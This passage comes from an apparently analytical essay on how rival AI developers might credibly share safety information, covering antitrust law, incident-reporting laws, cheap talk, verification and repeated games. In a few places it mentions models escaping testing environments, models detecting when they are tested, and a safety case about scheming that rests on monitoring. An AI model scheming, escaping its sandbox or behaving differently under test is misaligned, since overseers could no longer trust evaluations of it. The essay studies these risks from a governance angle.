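A competitor could use capability figures to time a release or decide how much to spend, and a company that turned out to be behind might lose investors and staff. Developers can also reveal this information by accident. Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that a competitor given access to an unreleased model for safety testing may be able to infer commercially sensitive facts from it.

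### Antitrust law as a cost

In the United States, a company that shares information with competitors also has to consider antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade, and courts usually apply one of two standards to them. Agreements to fix prices, divide markets or limit output are generally illegal *per se*, so a court will condemn them without asking whether they did any good. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms.

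Felstead thinks most safety collaboration, including joint testing and exchanging incident reports, would probably survive a challenge under the rule of reason. The risk is higher if companies exchange release dates or pricing plans, because knowing these can help them compete less hard without any formal agreement.

Legal doubt makes sharing risky even when it is lawful. A company that loses an antitrust suit can owe three times the damage it caused, and private plaintiffs and state attorneys general can sue whatever the federal agencies think. The Department of Justice and the FTC also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. According to an article in Just Security, employees of leading developers often cite their own lawyers' caution as a central reason they don't collaborate more. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry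 body through which six large companies share safety information, testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from even discussing how to counter distillation. The Just Security writers had developed an earlier version of the legislation they recommend, so they have a stake in showing that the law is an obstacle. They also acknowledge competitive pressure, which would explain some of the companies' silence.

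Agreements to pause development carry the greatest legal risk. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) examines a scheme in which a developer whose model failed a dangerous-capability test would stop work on it and notify the others, who would stop work on similar models. If each developer decided for itself whether to stop, there would be no agreement and little legal risk. A contract to stop could be illegal *per se* as a limit on output. An arrangement in which each developer contracted separately with the same outside auditor would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still restrict another's output.

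Felstead observes that the commitments, notices, checks and penalties that would make a pause effective would also help to prove that competitors had made an illegal agreement. A developer that binds itself to signal cooperative intent to its rivals may therefore increase its legal exposure. Safety might not be a defence either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

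Felstead proposes several remedies. Congress could expand the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which places qualifying joint research under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss. The act excludes agreements that restrict output, so pauses would need a narrow exception. Antitrust agencies could issue new guidance, or companies could ask the Department of Justice to review a specific plan in advance. Guidance would be quicker than legislation but wouldn't stop private suits. Advance reviews often take months, according to Just Security.

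Another remedy would be to copy the existing exemption for cybersecurity. In 2014 the two agencies announced that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange signs of a cyber threat, or defences against it, for cybersecurity purposes without violating antitrust law. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that this wording already covers some AI safety research, but would prefer an explicit exemption. Congress designed the 2015 law for conventional cyberattacks, and applying it to a model that misleads its testers would stretch its meaning.

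In July 2026 two senators introduced such an exemption for AI. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would protect exchanges of information about listed risks, including weapons, theft by hostile states and loss of control over AI. Recipients would have to limit their use of the information for other purposes, and companies would have to notify the Department of Justice before coordinating a delay. A company relying on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and exclusively to address a listed risk, though an insubstantial part of the action could serve other purposes. A disclosure made mainly to win a rival's trust might fail that test, unless a court accepted reassurance as a way of reducing the risk.

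In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an antitrust exemption so that rivals could coordinate a slowdown. Days later OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI was already working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety and saw no need for an antitrust waiver, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The two positions are compatible if Lehane meant sharing safety information, which the rule of reason would probably permit, and Amodei meant an agreement to limit output.

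AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a private suit filed within a week of Lehane's statement. The suit accuses the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers. It doesn't prove that they coordinated, but it supports Felstead's warning about private plaintiffs.

The request for an exemption was itself a signal to several audiences. Another developer could read it as a sincere offer to slow down, but FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, speaking for himself, said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulation and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He worried that established companies would use the two together to keep out challengers. Antitrust specialists whose views appear in the U.S.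 Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed an exemption too, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

Reducing legal exposure would probably increase sharing, but it could raise or lower trust. In the earlier table, legal and security exposure adds 0.8 to the cost of sharing capability figures for both trustworthy developers and exploiters. If other costs stay the same, only trustworthy developers share when this exposure is between 0.3 and 1.8. Above 1.8, neither type shares, so an exemption that lowered the exposure from 2.3 to 0.8 would make the signal possible. Lowering it from 0.8 to 0.2 would eliminate the signal, because exploiters would share too.

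An exemption could also make silence more revealing. A press release from the Office of Senator Banks (2026), one of the bill's sponsors, quotes Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI, who argues that companies able to coordinate without legal risk "lose the excuse for staying silent". In the first section's example of dangerous-capability tests, silence lowered trust from 0.4 to 0.09. If legal fears kept half of the sharers quiet, the sharing rates would fall from 90% and 30% to 45% and 15%. Sharing would be as good evidence as before, but silence would lower trust only to 0.30, because many of the silent developers would be following legal advice.

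### Disclosure that the law requires

Legally required disclosure is weak evidence of a developer's intentions. If reporting an incident costs a trustworthy developer 1 and an exploiter 2, and the expected penalty for hiding it is 3, both types report. Others can learn how to prevent the same accident, and may learn more than they would under a voluntary system, but they can't tell from the report which type sent it.

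California, New York and the European Union have enacted laws requiring developers of the most advanced models to report serious safety incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as signed in September 2025, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, gives them 72 hours and was due to take effect in January 2027. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Felstead notes that the same article also requires these providers to evaluate models and mitigate risks, which raises safety standards for all of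 them together.

Congress had not passed an equivalent by the autumn of 2026. One of the bills that cleared committee that summer would require incident reports and outside audits, but none of them had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

Compulsory reports also go to officials, who may not pass them on to competitors. California's law provides for public summaries of incidents, but only in anonymised form, so a rival could learn what kinds of accident were happening without knowing which developer had reported them.

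Compliance can still be informative where enforcement is weak. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company with billions in revenue. If officials had a one in ten chance of discovering a hidden incident, the expected fine would be at most $100,000, far less than reporting it might cost in lawsuits and lost customers. A developer that reported anyway would do so largely by choice. Rivals could learn from this only if they found out about the report and knew how easily the developer could have hidden the incident.

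Developers can also signal by doing more than the law requires. One that has 15 days to report an incident could tell its competitors on the second day, before it knows the cause, when its first account might still prove wrong and be used in a lawsuit. It could also describe near misses that fall outside the legal definition, or give competitors technical details that the regulator would keep confidential. An exploiter might be unwilling to warn competitors early if it had hoped to use the two weeks to release a product before anyone asked questions.

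When laws require more disclosure, developers have fewer ways to show good faith by sharing voluntarily. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act defines a critical safety incident broadly enough to include a loss of control that harms nobody. According to the forum post *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*, this covers any model that breaks out of its testing environment. If that reading is right and the bill becomes law, a developer could no longer show good faith merely by reporting such an escape, because the law would require the report, but the government would hear about many more escapes.

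## When can a rival believe what is shared?

In the earlier example, capability figures separated trustworthy developers from exploiters only because both types were assumed to report them truthfully. Losing its planned surprise accounted for 4.0 of an exploiter's net cost of 4.5. If it could send false figures, it would keep that surprise, and sharing would cost it only 0.5 and earn it trust worth 4. It would then share as readily as a trustworthy developer, and the rival would learn nothing. How much a disclosure reveals therefore depends on how well the rival can check it. Cheap talk, a message that costs nothing to send and that nobody can check, is one extreme.

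### Promises to cooperate

A promise is the simplest form of cheap talk. Aumann (1990), in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing*, argued that a promise to cooperate can be worthless even when both sides would gain by keeping it. A player that plans to defect still wants the other to cooperate, so it will make the same promise as a player that means it.

The objection applies to the payoff table. A trustworthy developer that has decided to race gets 3 if its rival cooperates and 1 if its rival races. An exploiter gets 5 and 1 in the same two cases. Whatever they plan to do, both types want the rival to cooperate, so both will promise to cooperate. The rival learns from the promise only that the sender wants it to cooperate, which it already knew.

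The economist Joseph Farrell thought that whether a rival can believe a promise depends on when the sender decides what to do. If a trustworthy developer promises first and expects its rival to believe it, it will then keep its word, because it gets 4 by keeping it and 3 by breaking it. If it has already acted, the promise can no longer affect its choice, and Aumann's objection holds in full. Schlag and Vida (2015) developed a formal theory that supports this distinction between talk about future plans and talk about past actions. But an exploiter whose rival believes it will break its word whether it decides before or after promising, because it gets 5 by breaking it and 4 by keeping it.

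Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested these arguments on 252 people in Barcelona, nearly all of them students. In the stag hunt, two cooperators earned 90 pesetas each and two defectors earned 70 each. A defector facing a cooperator earned 80, while the cooperator earned 50, 10 or 0, depending on the version. In each of ten rounds, one member of each pair told the other in writing which move they intended to make. Some senders had to commit to a move before writing the message, and their partners knew this. Other participants played a prisoner's dilemma.

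| Game and timing | Senders who signalled cooperation | Pairs in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, no message | – | 16% |
| Stag hunt, message before acting | 95% | 86% |
| Stag hunt, message after acting | 82% | 38% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, message before acting | 79% | 2% |

Promises helped a great deal in the stag hunt, even though Aumann's logic applied to it, but they helped much less when the sender had already acted. In the prisoner's dilemma, only about 10% of those who promised to cooperate did so.

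An earlier experiment was less encouraging. In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997), 160 people in Manchester played one of two similar stag hunts after both players announced their intentions simultaneously by computer. In one version, a defector earned the same whatever the other player did, and so had no reason to mislead the other player. Talk raised the rate of mutual cooperation from 2% to 70%. In the other version, a defector earned more if the other player cooperated, as in Aumann's example, and talk raised the rate only from 5.5% to 18.5%. Even when both players had promised to cooperate, they did so less than half the time.

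When Charness tried that second set of payoffs in Barcelona, with one written message per pair, 84% of pairs cooperated. Charness drew no firm conclusion about why the result differed. Two simultaneous announcements may be harder to interpret than one, or handwriting may be more convincing than a computer message. The two groups of students may also have expected different things of each other.

Players in all these games knew from the payoffs whether they faced a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, but rival developers don't know which they face. Suppose trustworthy developers promise to cooperate as often as Charness's stag hunters did (95%), and exploiters as often as the players in the prisoner's dilemma (79%). A promise would then raise a rival's trust from 0.4 to just under 0.45, still short of the 0.5 it needs. Promises are more useful to developers that already trust each other. Two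 such developers may still race because each expects the other to, a problem Charness's stag hunters solved by sending one written line.

### Exaggerated warnings

Developers also make claims about facts, such as how dangerous a new kind of model is. Two rivals both want to avoid a disaster, but one may want the other to slow down more than the danger warrants. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much an informed party can convey by talk alone when interests partly overlap.

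In a simple version of their model, the danger d lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The developer observes d and sends a message, and the rival then chooses how much to slow down, s. The rival wants s to equal d and loses (s − d)² if it doesn't. The developer wants s to equal d + b and loses (s − d − b)². The bias b is the extra slowing the developer wants, and both sides know its value.

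With a bias of 0.1, exact reports can't be believed. If the rival took them at face value, a developer that observed a danger of 0.5 would report 0.6. A rival that knew this would subtract 0.1 from every report, and the developer would then exaggerate further. Only rough categories survive. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, a set of course notes, derives where the boundaries between them must lie, given that a developer exactly on a boundary must find the messages on either side equally good:

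next boundary = 2 × this boundary − previous boundary + 4b

With two messages, the outer boundaries are 0 and 1 and the middle one is x, so 1 = 2x + 4b, or x = 1/2 − 2b. A bias of 0.1 puts x at 0.3. "Low danger" then means anything from 0 to 0.3, and the rival slows by the average, 0.15, while "high danger" means anything from 0.3 to 1, and the rival slows by 0.65. A developer that has observed exactly 0.3 would like its rival to slow by 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65. A third message would be possible only if the bias were below 1/12, or about 0.083. x falls to zero at a bias of 0.25, and at that bias or above, the rival can learn nothing from what the developer tells it.

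The "low danger" message is more precise than the alarm. It covers less than half as much of the danger scale as the alarm does, because a developer that wants its rival to slow down has little reason to understate a danger. A developer raises the same alarm whether it has found a moderate danger or a catastrophic one, so the rival overreacts to the moderate danger and underreacts to the catastrophic one.

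The developer's bias hurts the developer too. The rival's average loss is 0.083 if it hears nothing useful and 0.031 with two messages. The developer's average loss is always 0.01 higher, so with two messages it loses 0.041. If the rival could see the danger for itself, the developer would lose only 0.01. A developer with a modest bias would therefore gain by making its findings checkable, even though it could no longer exaggerate.

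An exploiter would probably have a larger bias than a trustworthy developer, since it gains more when a rival holds back. In practice, the rival has to guess both the developer's bias and the danger. The companies' commercial record makes this harder. Axios observed in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) that AI companies had spent years warning of extraordinary danger while the business of building the technology grew.

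A developer's comparison of two dangers can be more credible than its warning about either one. Wolitzky describes a model in which a seller has two goods, the buyer will take at most one, and the seller doesn't care which. The buyer can then believe the seller about which is better, and the chance of a sale rises from one half to two thirds. Similarly, rivals might believe a developer that ranked its models' hacking abilities as more worrying than their biological ones, while doubting its account of how bad either was. But this works only if the developer has no stake in which danger its rivals tackle. Wolitzky questions how robust such results are, since even a slight preference between the options could determine what the speaker says.

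### Evidence that a developer can withhold but not fake

When the receiver can verify information, the sender cannot lie about it and can only choose whether to disclose it. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that this might be enough to lead senders to disclose everything, because receivers would treat silence as bad news.

Suppose a developer's score on a safety test is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 5, and the developer wants its rival to think the score is high. If the rival assumed that silent developers averaged 3, developers with a 4 or 5 would publish. Silence would then indicate a score of 1 to 3, with an average of 2, so developers with a 3 would publish too. The average for silent developers would drop to 1.5, and developers with a 2 would also publish. Only developers with a 1 would stay silent, so a sceptical rival would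 know every score, even without a law requiring disclosure.

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that the argument fails if the sender may have nothing to disclose. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the developer hasn't run the test, and it has no way to prove this. Now developers that scored 1 or 2 can hide among the untested. The untested would have scored 3 on average, and the hiders, who make up 24% of all developers, average 1.5. A rival that hears nothing should therefore expect a score of

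(0.4 × 3 + 0.24 × 1.5) / 0.64 ≈ 2.44

Rivals infer a score above 2 from silence, so developers that scored 1 or 2 stay silent, while a developer that scored 3 still publishes. If the chance that a developer had not run the test fell to 10%, silence would imply a score of about 1.71, and only a developer that scored 1 would hide its result. Rivals would therefore learn more if an outside body confirmed which developers had run the test, even if it never saw the scores. Other innocent reasons for silence, such as legal advice or security, also help developers hide bad results.

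People may also fail to draw the right conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which senders could disclose private information truthfully or withhold it. They withheld information when it was unfavourable. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback on what it had concealed. On average, senders predicted receivers' behaviour accurately, and how much they withheld depended closely on those predictions. A developer may not learn for years, if ever, what a rival's silence concealed, so it gets little of the feedback that would make it more sceptical. In Yoder and Haynes's reassurance game, by contrast, many players were too wary of partners who had cooperated. If rivals undervalue openness and are too trusting of silence, a developer has less reason to share than the theory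 implies.

Genuine evidence can mislead when the sender chooses which pieces to show. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 0.2 chance that a class of models is dangerous. A test gives an alarming result 60% of the time if the danger is real and 10% of the time if it isn't. If a developer announces one test in advance and the result is alarming, the rival should raise its estimate to 0.6. But if the rival assumes the developer ran ten independent tests and showed only the worst result, it should raise its estimate only to about 0.28, because ten tests would produce at least one false alarm 65% of the time even if the danger weren't real. The rival therefore needs to know how many tests the developer ran as well as what the published one found.

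### Two laboratories with private warnings

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, describes two competing AI labs, each with a private system for detecting signs of danger. Each lab decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. In the model, the race delays action partly because a lab that receives alarming evidence may suspect its rival of exaggerating the risk to slow it down.

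One result is what the paper calls a hysteresis trap. Hysteresis means that a system's present state depends on its past as well as on current conditions. The labs fear losing their place in the race, so they set too high a risk threshold for acting, and even compelling warnings don't lead to joint action.

Such a trap could work as follows. Suppose a disaster has probability r and each lab would lose 10 if it happened. A safety project by one lab halves the risk, and projects by both remove it. Compared with carrying on as before, a lab that runs a project gives up 1 if the other lab runs one too, and 4 if it doesn't, because it then also falls behind. Acting alone reduces a lab's expected loss from a disaster by 5r, which is worth giving up 4 only if r is above 0.8. Joining a rival that is already acting also saves 5r but means giving up only 1, so it is worthwhile if r is above 0.2. Between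 0.2 and 0.8, labs keep doing what they are already doing, whether that is racing or cooperating. A warning that raised both labs' estimates of r from 0.1 to 0.5 would not stop a race, though at 0.5 each lab would be better off by 4 if both acted.

American developers describe a similar fear. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that companies and policymakers worried that slowing alone would cede the frontier to China. Better evidence of danger would not remove this worry unless each side expected the other to act on it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) illustrates this with a scenario in which a rogue AI system's cyberattack kills hundreds of people. Governments all accept the warning and agree to limit new training runs, but still need verification to be sure the others comply.

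The ICML paper's other main result is that selective disclosure can undermine trust in all the evidence that the labs share, even when the danger is real. A lab may show only its most alarming evidence to make that danger look more severe, but the ten-test example suggests that once a rival suspects selection, it discounts even a result that the sender did not select. A lab that sincerely wants joint action can therefore weaken its own case by leaving out the reassuring results.

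The paper concludes that a warning is most credible when the lab receiving it is close to verifying the evidence for itself, because that lab would soon discover an exaggeration. If the sender gains 2 from a successful exaggeration and loses 3 if caught, exaggerating benefits it on average only when the chance of being caught is below 40%. The chance may well be higher than that if the rival can repeat the test within weeks, but probably not if the rival is two years behind.

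A leading lab will usually be the first to see a danger that appears only in more capable models, when nobody else can check its findings. As rivals catch up, its warnings become easier to believe, but a close race can make pausing harder, as in the model by Roussel and colleagues. The leader could partly solve this problem by giving its rivals, or someone they trust, enough access to reproduce the result before the rivals can build such a model themselves.

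The ICML paper also examines whether current warning systems are strategy-proof, meaning that nobody can gain by manipulating them. It offers a simple way to score warnings, based on a published safety case about scheming. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe, and scheming is an AI system's covert pursuit of aims its developers didn't intend. A rival can check a safety case only as far as the evidence supplied with it allows. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found that Google DeepMind's argument relied on human reviewers and monitoring being effective. In support, the argument cited a threat analysis that the external reviewers had not received, and it gave no operational evidence. The claim may still be correct, but a rival would have to take that part on trust.

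Labs could also send their warnings to someone other than a competitor. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which borrows from the Basel III rules for banks, proposes sending early signs of a model turning against its developers' aims to an independent working group on loss of control. The group would have no product to protect and could compare reports from several labs. Wolitzky's notes explain why comparison helps. If two informed senders know that a disagreement between them will lead the receiver to do something both dislike, each has a reason to tell the truth as long as it expects the other to. Comparison would fail if the labs coordinated their reports or had observed different things.

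### Ways to make disclosures checkable

A developer can let its rival run the tests, as OpenAI and Anthropic did for each other in 2025. The rival then doesn't have to trust anyone's report and can choose questions the developer might have avoided. But the rival still needs to know that it is testing the model the developer uses internally, since the developer could submit a safer version. Current models can sometimes detect when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test doesn't prove that a model will behave well in real use. Testing may also reveal commercially valuable abilities to the rival.

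An outside evaluator can examine the evidence and tell the rival only whether a claim is true, so the developer reveals less to the rival. The rival then has to trust the evaluator, which may depend on the developer for access or income. To address selective disclosure, auditors could go beyond testing a model and inspect records to find out how many tests a developer ran, whether it reported the failures, and whether it followed its own safety rules.

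None of these checks measures a developer's intentions, so an exploiter with excellent test results will pass an honest evaluation of them. But agreeing to a thorough inspection can still reveal whether a developer is trustworthy. In the capability example, a reliable audit would restore the 4.0 loss that an exploiter could avoid by lying, so only trustworthy developers would agree to share. An imperfect audit can also help. If trustworthy developers always pass and 30% of exploiters also pass, a pass raises trust from 0.4 to about 0.69.

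Researchers disagree about how much of AI development outsiders could check. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) calls AI development fundamentally unverifiable, because a developer can copy a model instantly and train another in secret, whereas making nuclear weapons requires large plants and detectable materials. The policy researcher Miles Brundage is more hopeful in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, because AI development requires inputs that others can track, above all computing power, and depends on people, who respond to incentives.

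The two views partly concern different things, since a training run that fills a large data centre is easier to detect than a copied file or a new idea. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) presents what it calls early work on the harder problem of how governments could check compliance with limits on research into better algorithms. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race to AGI and finds that a leader could put safety first if reliable monitoring confirmed that its rival would remain unable to deploy AGI for a long time. That would require evidence about the rival's whole programme, far more than a score from one model.

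Brundage wants developers and governments to be able to show that an AI system, or the organisation behind it, is not a significant danger to others. Outsiders should have high confidence that the developer won't cause a catastrophe by accident, help someone else cause one, or let thieves steal its models. They should also be able to rely on its statements about risks and uses, and trust that it has no current plan to harm others. If it later formed such a plan, others should see signs of it early enough to respond. Brundage thinks that without this evidence developers will cut corners on safety for fear that less careful rivals will overtake them.

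His proposed research would first identify what information can establish these points without sacrificing too much intellectual property, privacy or security. Neutral auditors could vouch for some claims without releasing all the evidence. Rivals could share a little at a time, with each step depending on the other's response. Legal requirements would spare a company the commercial risk of disclosing alone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes related priorities, such as secure facilities for outside evaluation and hardware that would let companies or states prove they are keeping commitments without exposing proprietary information.

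Brundage also proposes paying whistleblowers anywhere in the world who expose false claims of safety, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does for financial fraud. An employee might know of a secret data centre, or know that a lab had chosen a misleading model to show its auditors, and outside tests could easily miss both. The scheme would need safeguards against invented accusations, leaks of dangerous technology and retaliation.

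Finally, Brundage wants prominent trials of these methods. His model is the Joint Verification Experiment, in which the United States and the Soviet Union tested whether they could detect underground nuclear explosions. Trials could begin with companies, and militaries might eventually test each other's AI systems. Nuclear and chemical inspections suggest that rivals can sometimes check sensitive facilities without learning every secret, although states have also made false declarations under arms-control agreements. Brundage acknowledges that better methods might go unused. A military may want its AI to look threatening to deter an enemy, and any developer may find that proving itself harmless would limit its freedom of action too much.

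## Can repeated dealings keep rivals sharing?

Checks can show whether a particular disclosure is true, but a sharing arrangement has to last for years, and a developer can break one without lying. It can withhold a result, share only trivial findings, or delay sharing a safety technique until the technique is out of date. It can also share everything it promised but use what its rivals share to race against them.

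Rivals discover some of these breaches sooner than others. If the two sides agreed on dates, a rival will notice a late delivery within weeks. It may not learn that its research sped up a competitor's product until the product appears, and it may never learn that the competitor withheld a result. The time between a breach and its discovery, called the detection lag, largely determines whether the threat of retaliation can keep an exploiter sharing.

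### The threat of retaliation

Suppose two developers play the game in the payoff table every month, with no fixed end. In this version, cooperating means sharing as agreed and keeping to a safe pace, and racing means committing any of the breaches above. Once either developer discovers a breach, both race in every later month, a rule called a grim trigger. Each developer values a payoff next month at δ times the same payoff today, where δ is a fraction called the discount factor.

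A trustworthy developer has no reason to break the arrangement, because it gets 4 a month by cooperating and only 3 by racing against a cooperator. An exploiter also gets 4 by cooperating. If it breaks the arrangement, it gets 5 a month for the L months before its rival finds out and 1 a month after that. As a monthly average that gives later months less weight, the breach is worth 5(1 − δ^L) + δ^L, or 5 − 4δ^L. The exploiter therefore keeps sharing if

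4 ≥ 5 − 4δ^L, which gives δ^L ≥ 1/4

If the rival discovers a breach after one month, δ has to be at least 0.25. The minimum rises to 0.71 with a lag of four months and 0.89 with a lag of twelve. The 0.25 is the monthly gain from a breach (5 − 4 = 1) divided by the monthly loss once the rival responds (5 − 1 = 4). If an undetected breach were worth 13 a month instead of 5, this ratio would be 0.75, and δ would have to be about 0.98 with a twelve-month lag.

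These requirements should be easy to meet if the race is certain to continue. A company that discounts the future by 1% a month has a δ of 0.99, and it would keep sharing even if its rival took eleven years to discover a breach. But if the race has a chance h of ending each month, the exploiter multiplies δ by 1 − h, because the race may end before its rival can retaliate.

| Chance that the race ends each month | Effective discount factor | Longest detection lag at which an exploiter keeps sharing |
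|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.99 | 137 months |
| 2% | 0.97 | 45 months |
| 5% | 0.94 | 22 months |
| 10% | 0.89 | 12 months |
| 30% | 0.69 | 3 months |

A decisive lead has the same effect as the end of the race, because a developer that is far enough ahead no longer cares whether its rival shares. If each has a 5% chance of happening in a given month, the effective discount factor is about 0.89, and the longest workable lag falls from 22 months to 12.

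Breaking the arrangement may itself produce an unassailable lead. If such a lead is worth 20 a month, the effective discount factor is 0.95 and the lag is twelve months, an exploiter would break the arrangement if a year of secret racing gave it more than an 11% chance of that lead. Without any chance of the lead, it would keep sharing.

The threat would fail completely between two exploiters who both knew which month would be the last. Neither could punish the other after that month, so both would race in it. They would then have nothing to lose by racing in the month before, and so on back to the first. People don't reason this strictly. Andreoni and Samuelson note in *Building rational cooperation* (2006) that in prisoner's dilemmas with a fixed number of rounds, cooperation declines as the end approaches but doesn't disappear. AI developers don't know which month will be their last, but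 they may come to believe that it is near. If they expect sharing to collapse at that point, they have fewer months of cooperation left to protect, which gives an exploiter reason to break the arrangement earlier still.

### What a good record shows

When the threat of retaliation is strong enough, exploiters share as reliably as trustworthy developers do. With an effective discount factor δ of 0.94 and a lag L of four months, δ^L is about 0.78, well above the threshold of one quarter, so both types share every month. If a rival's trust in a developer starts at 0.4, it should still be 0.4 after five years of perfect conduct. The rival can infer from that record that the developer had good incentives, but not how it would act under different incentives.

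A clean record is more informative where the threat is weaker. Suppose an exploiter has a 20% chance of breaking the arrangement in any month, and its rival would notice at once. After twelve clean months, only about 7% of exploiters would still be sharing, and trust would have risen from 0.4 to 0.91. If the rival noticed only after four months, it would know only that the first eight months were clean, and trust would be 0.80.

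A rival can rely on an arrangement like this without trusting its partner, just as it could rely on a large enough fine to deter cheating. But the rival may mistake reliability for good intentions and keep relying on its partner after the incentives have changed. A developer that has shared for years to avoid retaliation may stop once it is close to finishing, or once it finds a way to hide its work. If it keeps sharing when its rival can no longer punish it, that is much better evidence of its type.

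### Sharing to get the next idea

Competitors can also keep sharing without any threat if each needs the other's latest idea to produce its own next one. Suppose two companies take turns improving a method for catching deceptive models. Each improvement builds on the one before, so a company that hides its latest improvement gets nothing more from the other. Let f be the chance that a company finds a further improvement on its turn, k the value of each improvement as a fraction of the previous one's value, and s the share of each company's customers that the other also competes for.

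Set the value of the latest improvement at 1. A company that hides it gains s, because it has an advantage over its rival among the customers they compete for. If it shares, it can expect a series of further improvements worth fk + f²k² + …, but it profits from them only among the customers it has to itself, since its rival will have them too. Sharing is therefore better when

(1 − s) × fk / (1 − fk) ≥ s, which simplifies to fk ≥ s

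With f = 0.5 and k = 0.95, the companies keep exchanging ideas as long as they compete for no more than 47.5% of their customers. The exchange would break down if new ideas did not depend on old ones, because a company could pass on a worthless idea, still receive a genuine one in return, and be far ahead by the time the other found out.

The same logic limits how far good ideas spread. To begin an exchange with a third company, one of the original two would have to give away everything the pair had worked out in the hope of getting one new improvement back. If neighbouring companies compete for 10% of their customers, a company will do this only while the pair has accumulated six or fewer improvements. Half-developed ideas can therefore spread through a whole industry, but the most valuable ones stay with the pair that produced them.

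In a race for a single prize, the developers compete for nearly everything, so they will keep capability research to themselves. Sharing safety techniques that customers don't notice is closer to the case where s is small. An exploiter that needs its rival's next safety idea will share for the same reason as anyone else, so this kind of exchange can be honest and useful but is only weak evidence of cooperative intent.

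### Comparing reports

Rivals can retaliate only if they have some sign of a breach. Awaya and Krishna (2019) show in *Communication and cooperation in repeated games* that rivals who can't observe each other's conduct can sometimes detect a breach by comparing their reports.

One of their examples translates easily to AI. Each month, two developers must judge whether a new kind of model is dangerous. A developer that does the work of investigating is right 99% of the time, and one that skips it is right half the time. Each gets a payoff of 2 if both do the work and 0 if neither does. If only one does the work, it gets −1 and the other gets 3. Neither can see whether the other did the work or infer it from its own results. If they never talk, both skip the work.

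Now suppose the developers announce their answers to each other at the same time every month, and cooperate until the first disagreement. They agree 98% of the time if both did the work, but only half the time if either skipped it. Lying doesn't help, because reporting the opposite answer after doing the work raises the chance of disagreement from 2% to 98%. Cooperation is then stable for any discount factor above one half, as long as the developers' tests are accurate enough.

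Even if both developers do the work, honest mistakes will eventually make their test results disagree, and they will stop cooperating. With a discount factor of 0.9, this lowers their average payoff from 2 to 1.70. If their tests were right only 95% of the time, the results would disagree in almost one month in ten, and the average would fall to 1.08.

Comparing reports can also fail completely. In another of Awaya and Krishna's examples, the two sides' private information matches closely only when both defect. A player that defects alone can then report at random and look exactly like a cooperator, so communication achieves nothing. Something similar could happen if two developers skipped their own tests and took their answers from the same public benchmark. Their reports would agree, and both developers would seem to have done the testing.

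Awaya and Krishna had earlier applied the idea to companies that might secretly undercut an agreed price. Regular reports that let AI developers police a safety arrangement could also help a cartel.

### Starting small

Rivals that distrust each other can limit their losses by sharing little at first and more as their record of cooperation grows. As in Kydd's two-round game, the early exchanges help only if exploiters don't wait for bigger ones. *Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) studies this problem over many periods. In each period, one party sets the stakes, and the other either cooperates or betrays the first party and ends the relationship. The first party doesn't know how much the second would gain by betrayal.

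A simple calculation with their payoffs shows how slowly the stakes may have to grow. Suppose that, for each unit of stakes, an exploiter gets 1 per period from cooperating and 20 from betraying. With a discount factor of 0.9, cooperating forever at constant stakes is worth only 10, so the exploiter will betray at some point. If the stakes are 1 now and g next period, betraying now is worth 20, and waiting a period to betray is worth 1 + 0.9 × 20g, or 1 + 18g. The exploiter therefore betrays now only if g is at most 19/18, which is growth of less than 6% per period. At that rate, stakes that began at a quarter of their full level would take about 26 periods to reach it.

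After a few good periods, the party setting the stakes will also want to raise them faster than it had planned. An exploiter that expects this will cooperate longer. Hua and Watson therefore look for plans that the party setting the stakes would not want to change midway. In those plans, the stakes start low and rise gradually to their maximum.

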